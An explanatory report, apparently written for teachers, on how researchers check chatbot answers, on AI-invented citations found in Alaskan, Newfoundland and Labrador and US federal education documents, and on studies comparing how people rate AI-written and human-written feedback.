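Academic researchers should be better than most people at checking sources, because it is part of their job. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers use chatbots for work they had already planned, such as finding papers or understanding a new method. Most used ChatGPT-4o. The participants thought aloud for half an hour. To avoid influencing them, the observers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about checking.

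Many participants checked selectively. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a thesis. This saves time on material they never use, but by then they may have forgotten which of their ideas came from a chatbot. Researchers who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and went to the source, while those new to a topic often did not check at all. One admitted accepting information that sounded plausible. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one person similarly reported checking answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, which had not worked well for the statistics learners.

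When the researchers did check, they ran into several problems:

- One asked ChatGPT for sources three times and got invented references in a correct academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links.
- Some searched a paper for the chatbot's wording and could not find it, because the chatbot had paraphrased the text.
- Several found papers with promising titles that turned out not to address their question. The chatbot had also restated their request in its opening paragraph, which made the answer seem more relevant than it was.
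- One rejected a paper because a research search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, which was not what this researcher wanted.

A successful check could also make people less careful. One postdoctoral researcher had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked one up in the paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph and decided that it was correct, although the paper did not contain the quotation as written. She did not check the next two quotations.

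We can't tell from the study how often researchers check answers, because people who accept an answer without thinking about it have nothing to say aloud. But it does show that training and high stakes are not enough to make people check every claim. The participants would have to defend their sources to examiners or reviewers, and they still accepted some claims without checking them.

### What a missing or decorative source costs a teacher

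Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could not check an answer that came without sources, but a teacher can open a textbook or search the web. For a teacher, a missing source therefore mainly means more time spent checking. When participants were given links, they spent 2.11 minutes on a question if they opened one and 1.08 minutes if they did not. At that rate, checking 20 facts on a worksheet would add about 20 minutes, and finding the sources from scratch would take longer. A teacher without time to check may use an unchecked claim or drop a correct one. In the experiment, 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave no sources, and some of the answers they rejected were presumably right.

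A missing source is easy to notice, although some teachers in the workshops with Claude overlooked it. A decorative source, one that is irrelevant or does not support the claim, makes an unchecked answer look checked. Teachers who don't open it gain unjustified confidence, while those who do lose time and still have to find a real source. If the reference goes into a handout, colleagues and pupils may trust the claim because a teacher appears to have checked it.

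None of these studies was about teachers, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, while teachers usually ask about subjects they know something about. Teachers also generally have degrees, and Li and Aral found that links increased trust less among graduates than among other people, though graduates trusted AI answers more to begin with. The academic researchers are probably the closest comparison for a teacher preparing an unfamiliar topic, but they had more practice in tracing references and probably less time pressure.

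Teachers probably leave links unopened too, since people with very different backgrounds did so and a busy teacher has even more reason to skip them. Teachers who can open only a few should start with claims that may have changed recently, such as who holds an office or what an exam now covers. When Walters and colleagues asked models for an answer with a source, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current ones.

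## Invented references in education policy documents

Teachers also encounter bad references in government documents written for them. Education officials in Alaska (2024) and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador (2025) published policy documents that cited works nobody could find.

### Alaska's resolution on phones

In October 2024, Alaska's state board of education considered a resolution requiring the state education department to write a model policy on restricting phones in schools. The text that the department posted on its website before the meeting had six references, and four were false. The Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reprints the investigation by Claire Stremple of the Alaska Beacon, a non-profit news site.

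The false references named real journals. One listed "Banning mobile phones improves student performance: Evidence from a quasi-experiment" as an article in Computers in Human Behavior. Its web address opened a different article from that journal, "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook", and a search for the cited title found nothing. Two studies supposedly in the Journal of Educational Psychology had the same problem. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, reviewed the references for the Beacon and said they fitted the pattern of AI hallucinations exactly.

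When the Beacon asked for the studies, the department changed the online document, and its spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, said that many of the sources had been "placeholders" in a draft. Deena Bishop, the department's commissioner, later said that she had used generative AI to create the citations. Zadalis then explained that he had written the draft and Bishop had put it into an AI tool to look for additional sources. Neither the document nor the department's first explanation had mentioned AI.

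Bishop said that someone had posted a first draft by mistake, and that she had noticed the problem before the meeting and sent board members correct citations. The board adopted the resolution, but the version she said they had voted on still cited a nonexistent 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The new reference for this claim led to a real study about mental health, not achievement.

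It is hard to tell how much the false sources influenced the vote. Board members may have wanted phones out of classrooms regardless of the research, and Bishop told the Beacon that the mistakes had done no discernible harm. The resolution only started work on a model policy, and KTOO's *State education board releases proposed statewide cell phone policy* (2025) describes a draft that recommended restrictions without requiring them. Still, by Bishop's account, the members approved a text in which at least one claim about students had no source. They had also heard presentations on generative AI in education at the same meeting (Alaska Department of Education and Early Development, 2024).

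### Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year plan

Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord was meant to guide the province's education system for a decade, from early childhood to adult learning. The provincial government's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced the final report, which had 110 recommendations, on 28 August 2025. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, education professors at Memorial University, had led the work for 18 months. The work cost the province more than 755,000 Canadian dollars, according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*.

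On 12 September, the public broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the works cited did not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes the coverage at length. Sarah Martin, a political scientist at Memorial, had spent days going through the report and could not trace several of its references. Her first reaction was "This has to be right, this can't not be", because the document was so important. After reading the CBC story, James LeBlanc, a physicist at the same university, easily found some of the false references himself.

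Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) reports that Bernard Davis, the education minister, said only 15 of 450 sources, or about 3%, were false. But those 15 were the ones people had found so far, so the true share could have been higher.

Officials' explanations changed here too. On the day of the CBC story, Davis told reporters that he did not know how the errors had occurred, but that AI had played no part. The local radio station VOCM (2025) quotes him calling it "preposterous" to think someone would ask AI for a whole accord with 450 citations. That is a poor argument, because someone can write a document and use AI only for some of the references, as Bishop did. Three days later, Burke and Goodnough told CBC they could only assume the errors had arisen in government, after they submitted the report.

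The government took the report off the website. After an election brought in a new government, the education department called the "inaccurate citations and references generated by AI" unacceptable, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The department had hired a research and editing firm to review every reference, and it promised a new version in the new year. It has therefore admitted that AI generated the false references, but it did not identify who used AI or at what stage. The Independent inferred that the government may have been at fault, since the department also promised stricter controls on AI within government.

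The errors came to light early, so the province had probably based few decisions on the report. On the day of publication, Davis was still looking forward to an analysis of the recommendations. The new premier, Tony Wakeham, said his government would consider them one by one and fact-check the assumptions behind each.

Davis insisted that the false citations had never affected the body of the report or its recommendations. He could be right, if someone added them to a finished text. But the claims would still need support, and LeBlanc found that some of the report's key statements had a fake reference as their only source. In a statement carried by Education News Canada (2025), Dale Lambe, the president of the province's teachers' association, said that teachers had given their time and expertise in good faith and expected a credible document. Lambe said its credibility was now in question.

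### The film that never existed

The accord cited *Schoolyard Games*, a 2008 film from the National Film Board of Canada. The exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide, which uses made-up works to show how to format a bibliography. The guide's first page warns that many of its citations are fictitious.

Nobody has explained publicly how the citation got from the guide into the accord. A language model could have learned it from the guide and reproduced it without the warning, since models write references by producing likely text. Or a person could have copied the template and forgotten to replace it. Reviewers of the 418-page report missed the reference, and it stayed in the published version for two weeks. A spokesperson for the Film Board then confirmed that the film did not exist.

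### Later cases

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the rules for grants to local programmes that aim to reduce teenage pregnancy. Every programme would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how a healthy body functions. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations suing HHS, checked the seven references for this idea. Two of the articles did not exist. Three references had real authors but the wrong journals and slightly wrong titles, and the articles HHS had probably meant did not support its claims. One of those articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions. Nobody challenged the other two references.

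Judge Christopher Cooper called references like these "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This was an inference from the pattern of errors, not an admission by HHS.

The references mattered more legally than those in Alaska or Newfoundland. Congress reserved three quarters of the money for programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective, and HHS had noted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the new policy until a final ruling. The judge's objection went beyond the false references to conditions that were, in words quoted by K-12 Dive, "unreasonable or unexplained". Langreo (2026), in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*, reports that the court did not restore the funding that HHS had cancelled for more than 50 programmes.

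Education researchers have also published invented references. In May 2026, the two editors and the deputy editor of the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial on academic freedom that cited nonexistent articles and gave the wrong journals and author names for others. The publisher asked them to verify the references and retracted the editorial in November because their answers did not resolve its concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

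The journalist Warwick Mansell identified 46 problematic statements in a paper on how England holds secondary schools to account. Education Uncovered's *Nuffield-funded research paper on England’s school accountability system appears riddled with errors* describes references unrelated to the topics they were cited for. Mansell suspected over-reliance on AI. University College London, which jointly published the paper, defended it as careful and robust. However, the Centre for Education Systems, which led the project, has withdrawn it for revision.

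It can be very hard to tell whether a paper was written with AI. Stephen Vainker, a schoolteacher and independent researcher, flagged papers in British education journals partly because they contained stock phrases that became common after ChatGPT appeared. The British Educational Research Association, which runs the journals, called this method unsound. It announced 19 retractions in May 2026, but attributed them to manipulated peer review that it had uncovered independently. Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* (2026) reports that Vainker also alleged fabricated references in many other papers. That allegation is much easier to test, because anyone can look up a reference without knowing who or what wrote it.

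### Checking a reference in four steps

A teacher can check a reference like this:

1. Search for the exact title in quotation marks.
2. Confirm the author and venue with the publisher, for example on the journal's contents page or in a film catalogue.
3. Open the work and make sure it is the one in the reference.
4. Compare the work with the claim, including whom it studied, what it measured and what it found.

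A title search for *Schoolyard Games* could seem to succeed because the style guide contains the exact citation, and a hurried reader might stop there. Checking the venue exposes the problem. The National Film Board never made the film, so there is nothing to open or compare with the claim.

A title search finds no match for Alaska's reference on banning phones. The link leads to a genuine article in the right journal, so a reader who tested only the link would have had to notice that the article's title was different to catch the error.

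| Reference | Title search | Author and venue | Opening the work | Comparing the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schoolyard Games* | Matches a style guide | The Film Board has no such film | Nothing to open | Not possible |
| Alaska's study on banning phones | No match | Not in the journal issue given | Link opens a different article | Not possible |
| Alaska's replacement for the 2019 study | No problem reported | No problem reported | Real study | Does not cover achievement |
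| HHS's three misattributed articles | Similar titles only | Real authors, wrong journals | Real articles, once located | Do not support the claims |

The first two steps should catch most invented references. A real source that doesn't support the claim can pass the first three, so the reader also has to compare the work with the claim. In its correction, for example, Alaska's department replaced an invented reference with a real study, but half of the claim still had no support. A reader who checked only that the study existed would have missed this.

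People and chatbots both make mistakes in the titles of real works, so a failed title search does not prove that a work is invented. A search for the author's name with a few distinctive words from the title may still find it. A reader who searches this way might find the articles that HHS probably meant, and then discover that they don't support the claims.

Publishers of policy documents should check every reference. If the first two steps take five minutes per reference, checking the accord's 450 references would take one person about 38 hours, or roughly a working week, which is short compared with the 18 months the project took.

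A teacher can't spend a week checking the report's references, and a small random sample could easily miss every false one. It makes more sense to start with the claims that would change what happens in the classroom, especially those with only one reference.

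## How people judge AI-written and expert-written text

When Alaska's education department posted its resolution on phones, readers could not tell that AI had supplied some of the references. Had they known, some might have checked the references, and others might have dismissed the whole document. Researchers test such effects with label experiments, in which people judge the same text under different source labels (information about who or what wrote it). They also run blind comparisons, in which people judge unlabeled texts by different authors. Most of these studies use feedback on written work, and most of the people judging it are university students, including some future teachers.

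### 273 future teachers and 30 messages

*AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind comparison with 273 pre-service teachers at a German university, most of whom had taught for ten hours or less. They read a goal for a maths lesson, that pupils should be able to "recognise a right-angled triangle and understand the Pythagorean theorem". The researchers had built three mistakes into the goal: it had no activity verb, described the teaching rather than the learning, and packed several goals into one sentence.

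Each participant received one feedback message on this goal, drawn at random from a pool of 30. Ten experts, including professors of education and working teachers, wrote one message each, as did ten students near the end of the same kind of degree, whom the study calls peers. ChatGPT-4 wrote the other ten. The experts, peers and ChatGPT-4 all received the same instructions, which asked for 150 to 250 words, and the researchers used every message instead of picking the best. Participants guessed who had written their message, rated it on several scales from 1 to 10, and then rewrote the goal.

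Participants correctly identified the source of 46% of the peer messages, 40% of the expert messages and 36% of the LLM messages. With three possible answers, guessing at random would be right a third of the time. Part of the difference arises because participants answered "peer" 40% of the time and "LLM" only 29% of the time. At those rates, peer messages would have had the highest score even if participants had answered without reading the messages.

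A teacher who suspects that a text is AI-written needs to know how often such suspicions are right. Participants attributed 76 messages to the LLM, but it had written only 31 of them (41%), and humans had written the other 45. About a third of all the messages came from the LLM, so participants' suspicions were right only slightly more often than random picks would have been.

Length seems to have misled people. The messages they attributed to experts were about 39 words longer than those they attributed to the LLM, but experts and ChatGPT wrote messages of similar length, averaging 249 and 234 words, while peers averaged 130. Trained raters scored each message for quality, using criteria such as whether it explained its suggestions, but these scores had no clear relation to people's guesses about who wrote it.

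The participants in *Do teachers spot AI?*, including experienced teachers, could not identify ChatGPT's texts. In *Feedback on Feedback* (2025), Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues found that language students could not tell an LLM's feedback from their teacher's, although a few features revealed the author.

### Higher ratings for AI text that people took for human

Jacobsen and colleagues' participants also rated how useful the messages were. Grouping the ratings by who wrote each message gives very different results from grouping them by who participants thought wrote it.

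| Author | Usefulness of messages this author wrote | Usefulness of messages people attributed to this author |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 7.52 | 5.87 |
| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 |
| Peer | 5.98 | 7.00 |

ChatGPT's messages had the highest average rating of the three, but the messages people thought ChatGPT had written had the lowest. Ratings for fairness and acceptance followed the same pattern.

The clearest comparison is among the 85 people who received one of ChatGPT's messages. After an adjustment for the message's quality, those who thought a peer had written it rated it 1.22 points more useful than those who recognised it as AI. Those who thought an expert had written it rated it about one point higher than those who recognised it as AI, but only 23 people thought this, so the difference could be due to chance. People seem to have cared much more about whether the author was human than about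 whether the author knew the subject.

Jacobsen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of human sources. They may be right, but the participants chose the labels themselves, so someone who found a message unhelpful could have decided for that reason that a machine wrote it. The researchers accept this problem for comparisons between authors but argue that it does not affect the comparison within ChatGPT's messages, which all came from one pool. The shared pool does make it unlikely that better messages explain the gap. But two people can react differently to the same message, and the one who dislikes it may therefore attribute it to AI.

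### What people did with the feedback

On average, ChatGPT's messages pointed out 2.3 of the three mistakes, the experts' 2.2, and the peers' a little over one. When participants rewrote the goal, they followed 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the peers'.

Jacobsen and colleagues analysed 160 participants with complete data to see what predicted whether someone would carry out a suggestion, and only the coded quality of the message did. After accounting for quality, they found no significant effect of who had written the message, whether the participant had guessed correctly, or how highly the participant had rated it. The 52% therefore does not mean that people preferred AI advice. The analysis explained only a small share of the variation, so people must have had many other reasons for following a suggestion or not.

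A positive tone in a message was associated with higher ratings but not with more changes to the goal. Instructional content was associated with both, most strongly with changes.

The task instructions probably explain much of why beliefs about who wrote the feedback had no visible effect on the rewriting. They told participants to carry out the suggestions in the feedback and not to use their own ideas, so even a participant who thought the feedback was worthless AI text was supposed to follow it. Participants were also rewriting somebody else's goal, so they did not have to give up wording they were attached to. Beliefs about the author might matter more to a teacher who is free to ignore the feedback.

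The participants came from the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, and ChatGPT-4 has since had several successors, so the close match between AI and expert messages describes that period. In an older study, *Comparing generative AI and expert feedback to students' writing*, Jansen, Höft and colleagues asked 89 student teachers to judge unlabelled feedback on pupils' argumentative texts. The student teachers found the feedback from ChatGPT 3.5-Turbo useful for 59% of the texts and the experts' feedback useful for 88%. They preferred to give pupils the AI version 23% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and experts, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

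### Parents and health advice

Similar results appear outside education. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT* (Leslie-Miller et al., 2024), 116 parents rated texts about children's health, on subjects such as sleep and medication, without being told whether an expert or ChatGPT had written them. They rated ChatGPT's texts at least as highly as the experts'. Where the ratings differed, parents found ChatGPT's texts more trustworthy and accurate, and were more inclined to rely on them.

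An expert had supervised ChatGPT's texts, so they were probably better than what a parent would get by asking ChatGPT directly. The accuracy rating is also only an impression, because few parents can check a statement about a medicine. The result is therefore good evidence that lay readers find such text convincing, but weak evidence that it is accurate. Finding out whether answers drawn from expert material are more accurate would require comparing them with known facts.

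### The same message under two labels

Jacobsen and colleagues summarise an experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025), *Perceptions of teacher- versus AI-generated feedback*, in which AI produced all the messages. The researchers randomly labelled the messages as a teacher's or an AI's, so readers couldn't choose a label to fit their opinion of the text. Teachers rated the AI-labelled version as less credible, less useful and less fair, and 73% preferred the message with the teacher label. Explaining to them how an LLM produces its output did not change their evaluations.

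This is strong evidence from teachers that the label itself matters. It is hard to tell from the 73% how much it matters, because when two messages are about equally good, even a slight preference for human authors can decide the choice. If most people share that preference, the result is a large majority.

*Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* suggests why people prefer text labeled as human. In this experiment, 282 US college students read the same message, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human instructor. Those who saw the human label found it more useful, more relevant to them and easier to act on. They also thought the author had invested more in it, which explained why they found it more useful and easier to act on. Their opinion of AI's competence did not explain these differences. If students prefer an instructor's comment because it shows that somebody spent time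 on their work, better models won't remove the difference.

Ruwe and Kuklick (2026), in *Quality counts?*, conclude that the quality of feedback mattered more than whether it was labelled as coming from educators or an LLM. They gave 173 university students two versions of feedback. The weaker version contained an evaluation of the performance and a definition, and the stronger one added worked examples and references to the text. Some students thought the feedback came from educators, and others thought it came from an LLM. Students rated the stronger version higher under both labels, although the LLM label made the provider seem less trustworthy.

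Some studies find an advantage for AI. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus in which people trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's. People often judge material less favorably when it is labeled as AI-written, but a school planning to use such labels can't be sure how large the effect will be, or even that it will be negative.

### Before and after students learn the author

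Other researchers had the same students rate feedback twice, first blind and then with the true author revealed. The largest of these studies, *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (2025) by Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and colleagues, included 472 students from many degree programmes. Once the students knew the source, they rated AI feedback lower and their preference for human feedback grew. This held across academic levels, genders and fields of study.

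*Currently reading Nazaretsky et al. (2026) on “Who Gives Feedback Matters”* (Glessmer, 2025), a university teacher's account of the study, reports that each student compared two pieces of feedback on their own writing, one by a teacher and one by AI. Before learning who wrote which, most students credited the teacher with the piece they thought was better. Researchers thus observed students inferring the author from the quality, the same reverse reasoning that makes Jacobsen and colleagues' results hard to interpret.

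A companion paper, *Can students judge like experts?* (2026), by Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, compared the students' opinions with expert assessments. The AI and human feedback were of comparable quality when scored against a detailed rubric. The students' evaluations depended largely on how credible they found the provider, and much less on the quality of the feedback. Students may also not have known what to look for. Glessmer notes that very few mentioned advice on learning strategies, although many messages contained it.

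That seems to contradict Ruwe and Kuklick, whose students did respond to quality. The most likely explanation is that the messages in their study differed more in quality. Students can easily see that one message has worked examples and another has none. When two messages are about equally good, students have little to base their ratings on except the author.

### Useful feedback from a provider with low credibility

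A smaller British study shows that the same people can think well of an AI-written text and poorly of the AI that wrote it. In *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (2025), Zhang, Gao and colleagues recruited 91 psychology students and analysed data from 82. Each student saw three pieces of feedback on their own statistics assignment: one written by a teaching assistant, one written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one "co-produced" version in which Claude had revised the teaching assistant's comments. Students rated all three on scales from 1 to 5, then learned who had written each and rated them again.

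| | AI | Co-produced | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, blind | 4.12 | 4.03 | 3.17 |
| Usefulness, author known | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.25 |
| Genuineness, blind | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.19 |
| Genuineness, author known | 3.67 | 3.84 | 3.32 |
| Credibility of the provider, author known | 3.28 | 4.04 | 4.18 |

Learning who wrote the feedback hardly changed students' ratings of its usefulness. The AI feedback lost almost half a point for genuineness, meaning how authentic and sincere it seemed, but it still scored higher than the assistants' feedback. The students considered the assistants much more credible than the AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a strong bias against AI. However, they asked about credibility only after revealing who wrote the feedback, so there is no blind rating for comparison. A student could reasonably believe that an assistant who knows the course is generally more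 reliable and still get more out of the AI's longer explanation in a particular case.

The human assistants also had little chance to do their best work. Each marked about 30 students, and the researchers had arranged for them to write at least two or three lines on these questions. The study therefore compares AI with busy humans, which is realistic, but it doesn't show what students would think of an expert with more time.

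People found the co-produced feedback nearly as credible as the assistants' own, even though Claude had changed every message and made the last edit. Many people recommend combining AI with human judgement for good reasons, but those reasons depend on a person checking the final text. People may trust feedback with a label that mentions a teacher even if the teacher hasn't read the final version.

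These students were not much better than the German ones at recognising AI. When asked to pick out the AI feedback and the co-produced feedback, 41 of the 82 got neither right, the number expected if they had all chosen two different messages at random. But 23 got both right, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so some students could probably tell the difference. Those who had used AI in their education for longer were better at spotting the pure AI version. The task is easier with only one AI text and one human text to choose between. Zhang and colleagues report that 60% succeeded in *AI or Human?*, an earlier study of 457 students by Nazaretsky's group, where guessing would give 50%.

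### "Smart but evil"

Many of these experiments label the human author as a teacher or an instructor. The developers of a chatbot built on education research would more likely advertise its link to researchers. In *Smart but Evil?* (Merk and Rosman, 2019), student teachers read texts about well-known research findings, such as the benefits of learning from worked examples. The texts were attributed to different kinds of author, including scientists and practitioners. The student teachers rated the scientists higher than the practitioners on expertise, but lower on integrity and benevolence.

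The title exaggerates a little, because nobody found that student teachers think researchers are wicked. They think that researchers know a lot, but that teachers are more honest and better disposed towards them. Rosman and Merk later summarized that student teachers rate researchers' expertise above their integrity and benevolence "at least in contrast to their views on practitioners".

Whom pre-service teachers trust also depends on what they want to know. Hendriks, Seifried and Menz studied 389 pre-service teachers in 2021. Participants rated teachers above researchers on expertise, integrity and benevolence for practical advice about everyday school life, but rated researchers higher on expertise and integrity for theoretical explanations. So a pre-service teacher might trust a researcher to explain how memory works but ask a colleague how to teach vocabulary to a restless class.

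Rosman and Merk point out that teachers tend to favour sources based on experience over scientific evidence, which makes them more prone to misconceptions, for example about whether repeating a school year helps pupils' achievement. Even an experienced, well-meaning colleague may be wrong about such a question.

"Expert" is therefore too vague to use as a single label. A grounded tool whose answers are credited to "leading researchers" may seem competent but remote, while one whose answers are labelled "written by teachers" may win more trust with weaker evidence. Merk and Rosman's experiments predate today's chatbots, so they don't show whether pre-service teachers would prefer a researcher they find cold to a machine they find insincere. Jacobsen and colleagues' study provides a small hint, as participants gave similar ratings to messages they attributed to experts and to peers.

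### Why blind and labelled results differ

Readers who don't know who wrote a text can judge only the text itself, and LLMs are good at the things readers notice there, such as detail, clear structure and an encouraging tone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, labelling the source lowered ratings of genuineness but hardly changed ratings of usefulness. This may be because readers can tell whether an explanation is clear without knowing who wrote it, while knowing the source helps them judge whether the encouragement was meant.

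Telling readers who wrote two texts can reverse which one they rate higher, depending on how far apart the ratings were beforehand. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI feedback led human feedback on genuineness by 0.92 points when readers didn't know the source and by 0.35 when they did. The AI feedback kept its lead because the human feedback had scored so low to begin with. If the two had started level, the same shift would have put the human feedback 0.57 points ahead. Nazaretsky and colleagues' students compared feedback of similar quality, which would explain why disclosure changed their preferences more.

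Blind ratings are better for comparing texts, and labelled ratings are better for predicting how teachers will receive a tool that openly uses AI. Hiding the author would make AI feedback more popular, but it would also deprive readers of information they might reasonably use, such as whether they can ask someone about a comment.

### When ratings and behaviour part

People's ratings of feedback may not predict how they use it. The 282 US students found feedback with a human label more useful, but the label made no significant difference to how much they engaged with revising. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, the group that saw a teacher label gave slightly higher ratings, but the difference was not significant. The group that saw an AI label made significantly more changes to their texts, though not necessarily better ones. They may have made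 more changes because they treated comments labelled as AI as a checklist, but the experiment did not test this.

*Teacher, peer, or AI?* (2025), a randomised field experiment by Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, provides the clearest example of a mismatch between how students rated feedback and how much their work improved. Ninety students received feedback from a teacher, a peer or an LLM without knowing which. Those who received teacher feedback rated it as less fair and harder to accept than the other groups rated theirs, and they were less willing to revise their work. But their work improved the most in scientific argumentation and formal quality. The LLM's feedback produced the smallest improvement overall.

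This is the opposite of the order in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment, where people carried out the largest share of the LLM's suggestions. The tasks were very different. Correcting three planted mistakes in one sentence requires feedback that finds the mistakes, and ChatGPT-4 found most of them. Improving an argument in coursework requires feedback that points out its weaknesses, which can be unpleasant to read. Jacobsen and colleagues also cite a later paper by Weidlich's group, which found that students' ratings varied with the tone of a message, while their revisions were better when the guidance was targeted and instructive. A university that chose its feedback provider by student satisfaction could choose the one that helped least.

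Teachers' ratings can be just as poor a guide to their behaviour. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 serving teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw a pupil who had four answers right and deserved 8, while others saw one who had one right and deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers didn't need subject knowledge to work out the fair mark. They then gave their own mark.

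When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

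The teachers who left more of the AI's harshness in place still rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both situations, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. That could be right, but when the mark was harsh, teachers still considered the human grader more able, though by a smaller margin. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

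The label also accounted for the smaller part of the problem. Even when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague, they removed only about half of a three-point error that they could have found by counting to four, and little more than a third when the mark was too generous. The existing mark seems to have pulled their own towards it, regardless of who had supposedly given it. This is the closest study so far to a version of the statistics-tutor experiment with working teachers, though the planted error was a mark rather than a false statement, and teachers have less reason to be careful in a short online survey than when marking a real pupil's work.

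A school that uses AI marking could ask teachers to enter their own mark before they see the AI's. Neither the AI's mark nor the label on it could then influence theirs. But teachers would have to mark every exercise themselves, so AI marking would not save them that work.

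## Whether answers drawn from expert material are more accurate

Few studies directly test whether expert material makes chatbots more accurate. Some studies instead compare people who used a chatbot with people who used search or books, and others compare different ways of giving a model expert documents.

### Disability handouts and a textbook

In spring 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, 30 pre-service teachers at a university in the US Midwest wrote handouts about disabilities for an introductory course. The instructor had 16 of them use ChatGPT. The other 14 used their usual methods, such as Google, YouTube and books. Most worked in pairs or threes, so they produced only 12 handouts, and the researchers excluded one because it was plagiarised.

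Two researchers compared the other 11 with standard special education texts. They scored each handout from 1 to 3 on its definition of the disability, the characteristics of pupils who have it, the challenges it brings to the classroom, and strategies for teaching. The ChatGPT handouts averaged 2.83 and the others 2.15, a statistically significant difference. (The published description of the scale makes 1 the best score, but this must be a slip, because a perfect handout scored 12 over the four categories.)

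The two groups scored almost the same on teaching strategies, at 2.83 and 2.80, so the gap came from the other three categories, though none of these differences was significant on its own. One group without ChatGPT included autism and intellectual disability in its definition of specific learning disabilities, but US law treats them as separate categories. The ChatGPT handout on the same topic got full marks.

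The instructor took the students' academic readiness into account when assigning them to groups, so one group may have been stronger from the start. Nobody had told the comparison group not to use ChatGPT. The scoring rewarded completeness as well as accuracy. A handout needed at least five characteristics that matched the textbook, so an accurate handout with fewer would have lost marks.

This pilot used expert text as the answer key, so a student who copied the textbook would have scored full marks. It therefore compared two ways for beginners to find out what experts say, ChatGPT and unguided search. Even in early 2023, ChatGPT was at least as good as unguided search, but the pilot could not have shown that it was as good as the textbook.

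### Books, Google and ChatGPT

*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) compared books with Google and ChatGPT. The researchers first asked 75 educators, nearly half of them high school teachers, which source would work best for a busy university student studying an unfamiliar subject. Books were the choice of 39, Google of 27 and ChatGPT of nine. Several educators argued that textbooks are reliable because experts write them and other experts review them.

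The researchers then had 92 university students in South Korea study the solar system, statistical sampling and databases on three separate days. Each student used textbooks one day, Google another and ChatGPT-4o another. After 40 minutes of study, they drew a map of the concepts they had learned and took a nine-question multiple-choice test. They retook the same test two weeks later.

Students scored significantly lower immediately after using books than after using Google or ChatGPT. Two weeks later, scores for books and Google no longer differed significantly. The gap between books and ChatGPT had narrowed but was still significant on average across the three topics. The paper concludes that books are better for retention. Students did forget less of what they had learned from books, but they had learned less to begin with, and the results don't show that they ended up knowing more.

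The researchers made the PDF textbooks harder to use than necessary by turning off keyword search to imitate print. GPT also wrote the test questions, which may have helped students who had just read GPT's explanations.

The test scores suggest that ChatGPT made few serious errors on these topics, since many such errors would probably have led to worse results. But the scores don't measure how many of its answers were wrong. Expert material should help more with things that rarely appear in a model's training data, such as the wording of a local syllabus, than with standard university topics like these.

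The educators had good reason to trust textbooks, but a textbook is of little use to a student who can't find the right page in 40 minutes. Grounded tools are meant to combine the reliability of a textbook with the speed of a chatbot.

### AI and expert text after a fact-check

Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making for Topics*, compared AI-written with expert-written information in a laboratory study of 30 university students, half of whom studied chemical engineering or a related subject. Each student gave an opinion on eight issues in the news and then read five passages about each, some written by AI and others taken from media and other websites. They could change their opinion after reading the passages, and again after being told the sources. Four issues, such as the risks of long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, required some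 knowledge of chemistry, and the other four, such as banning TikTok, did not. For half the issues of each kind, the researchers presented AI text as human and human text as AI.

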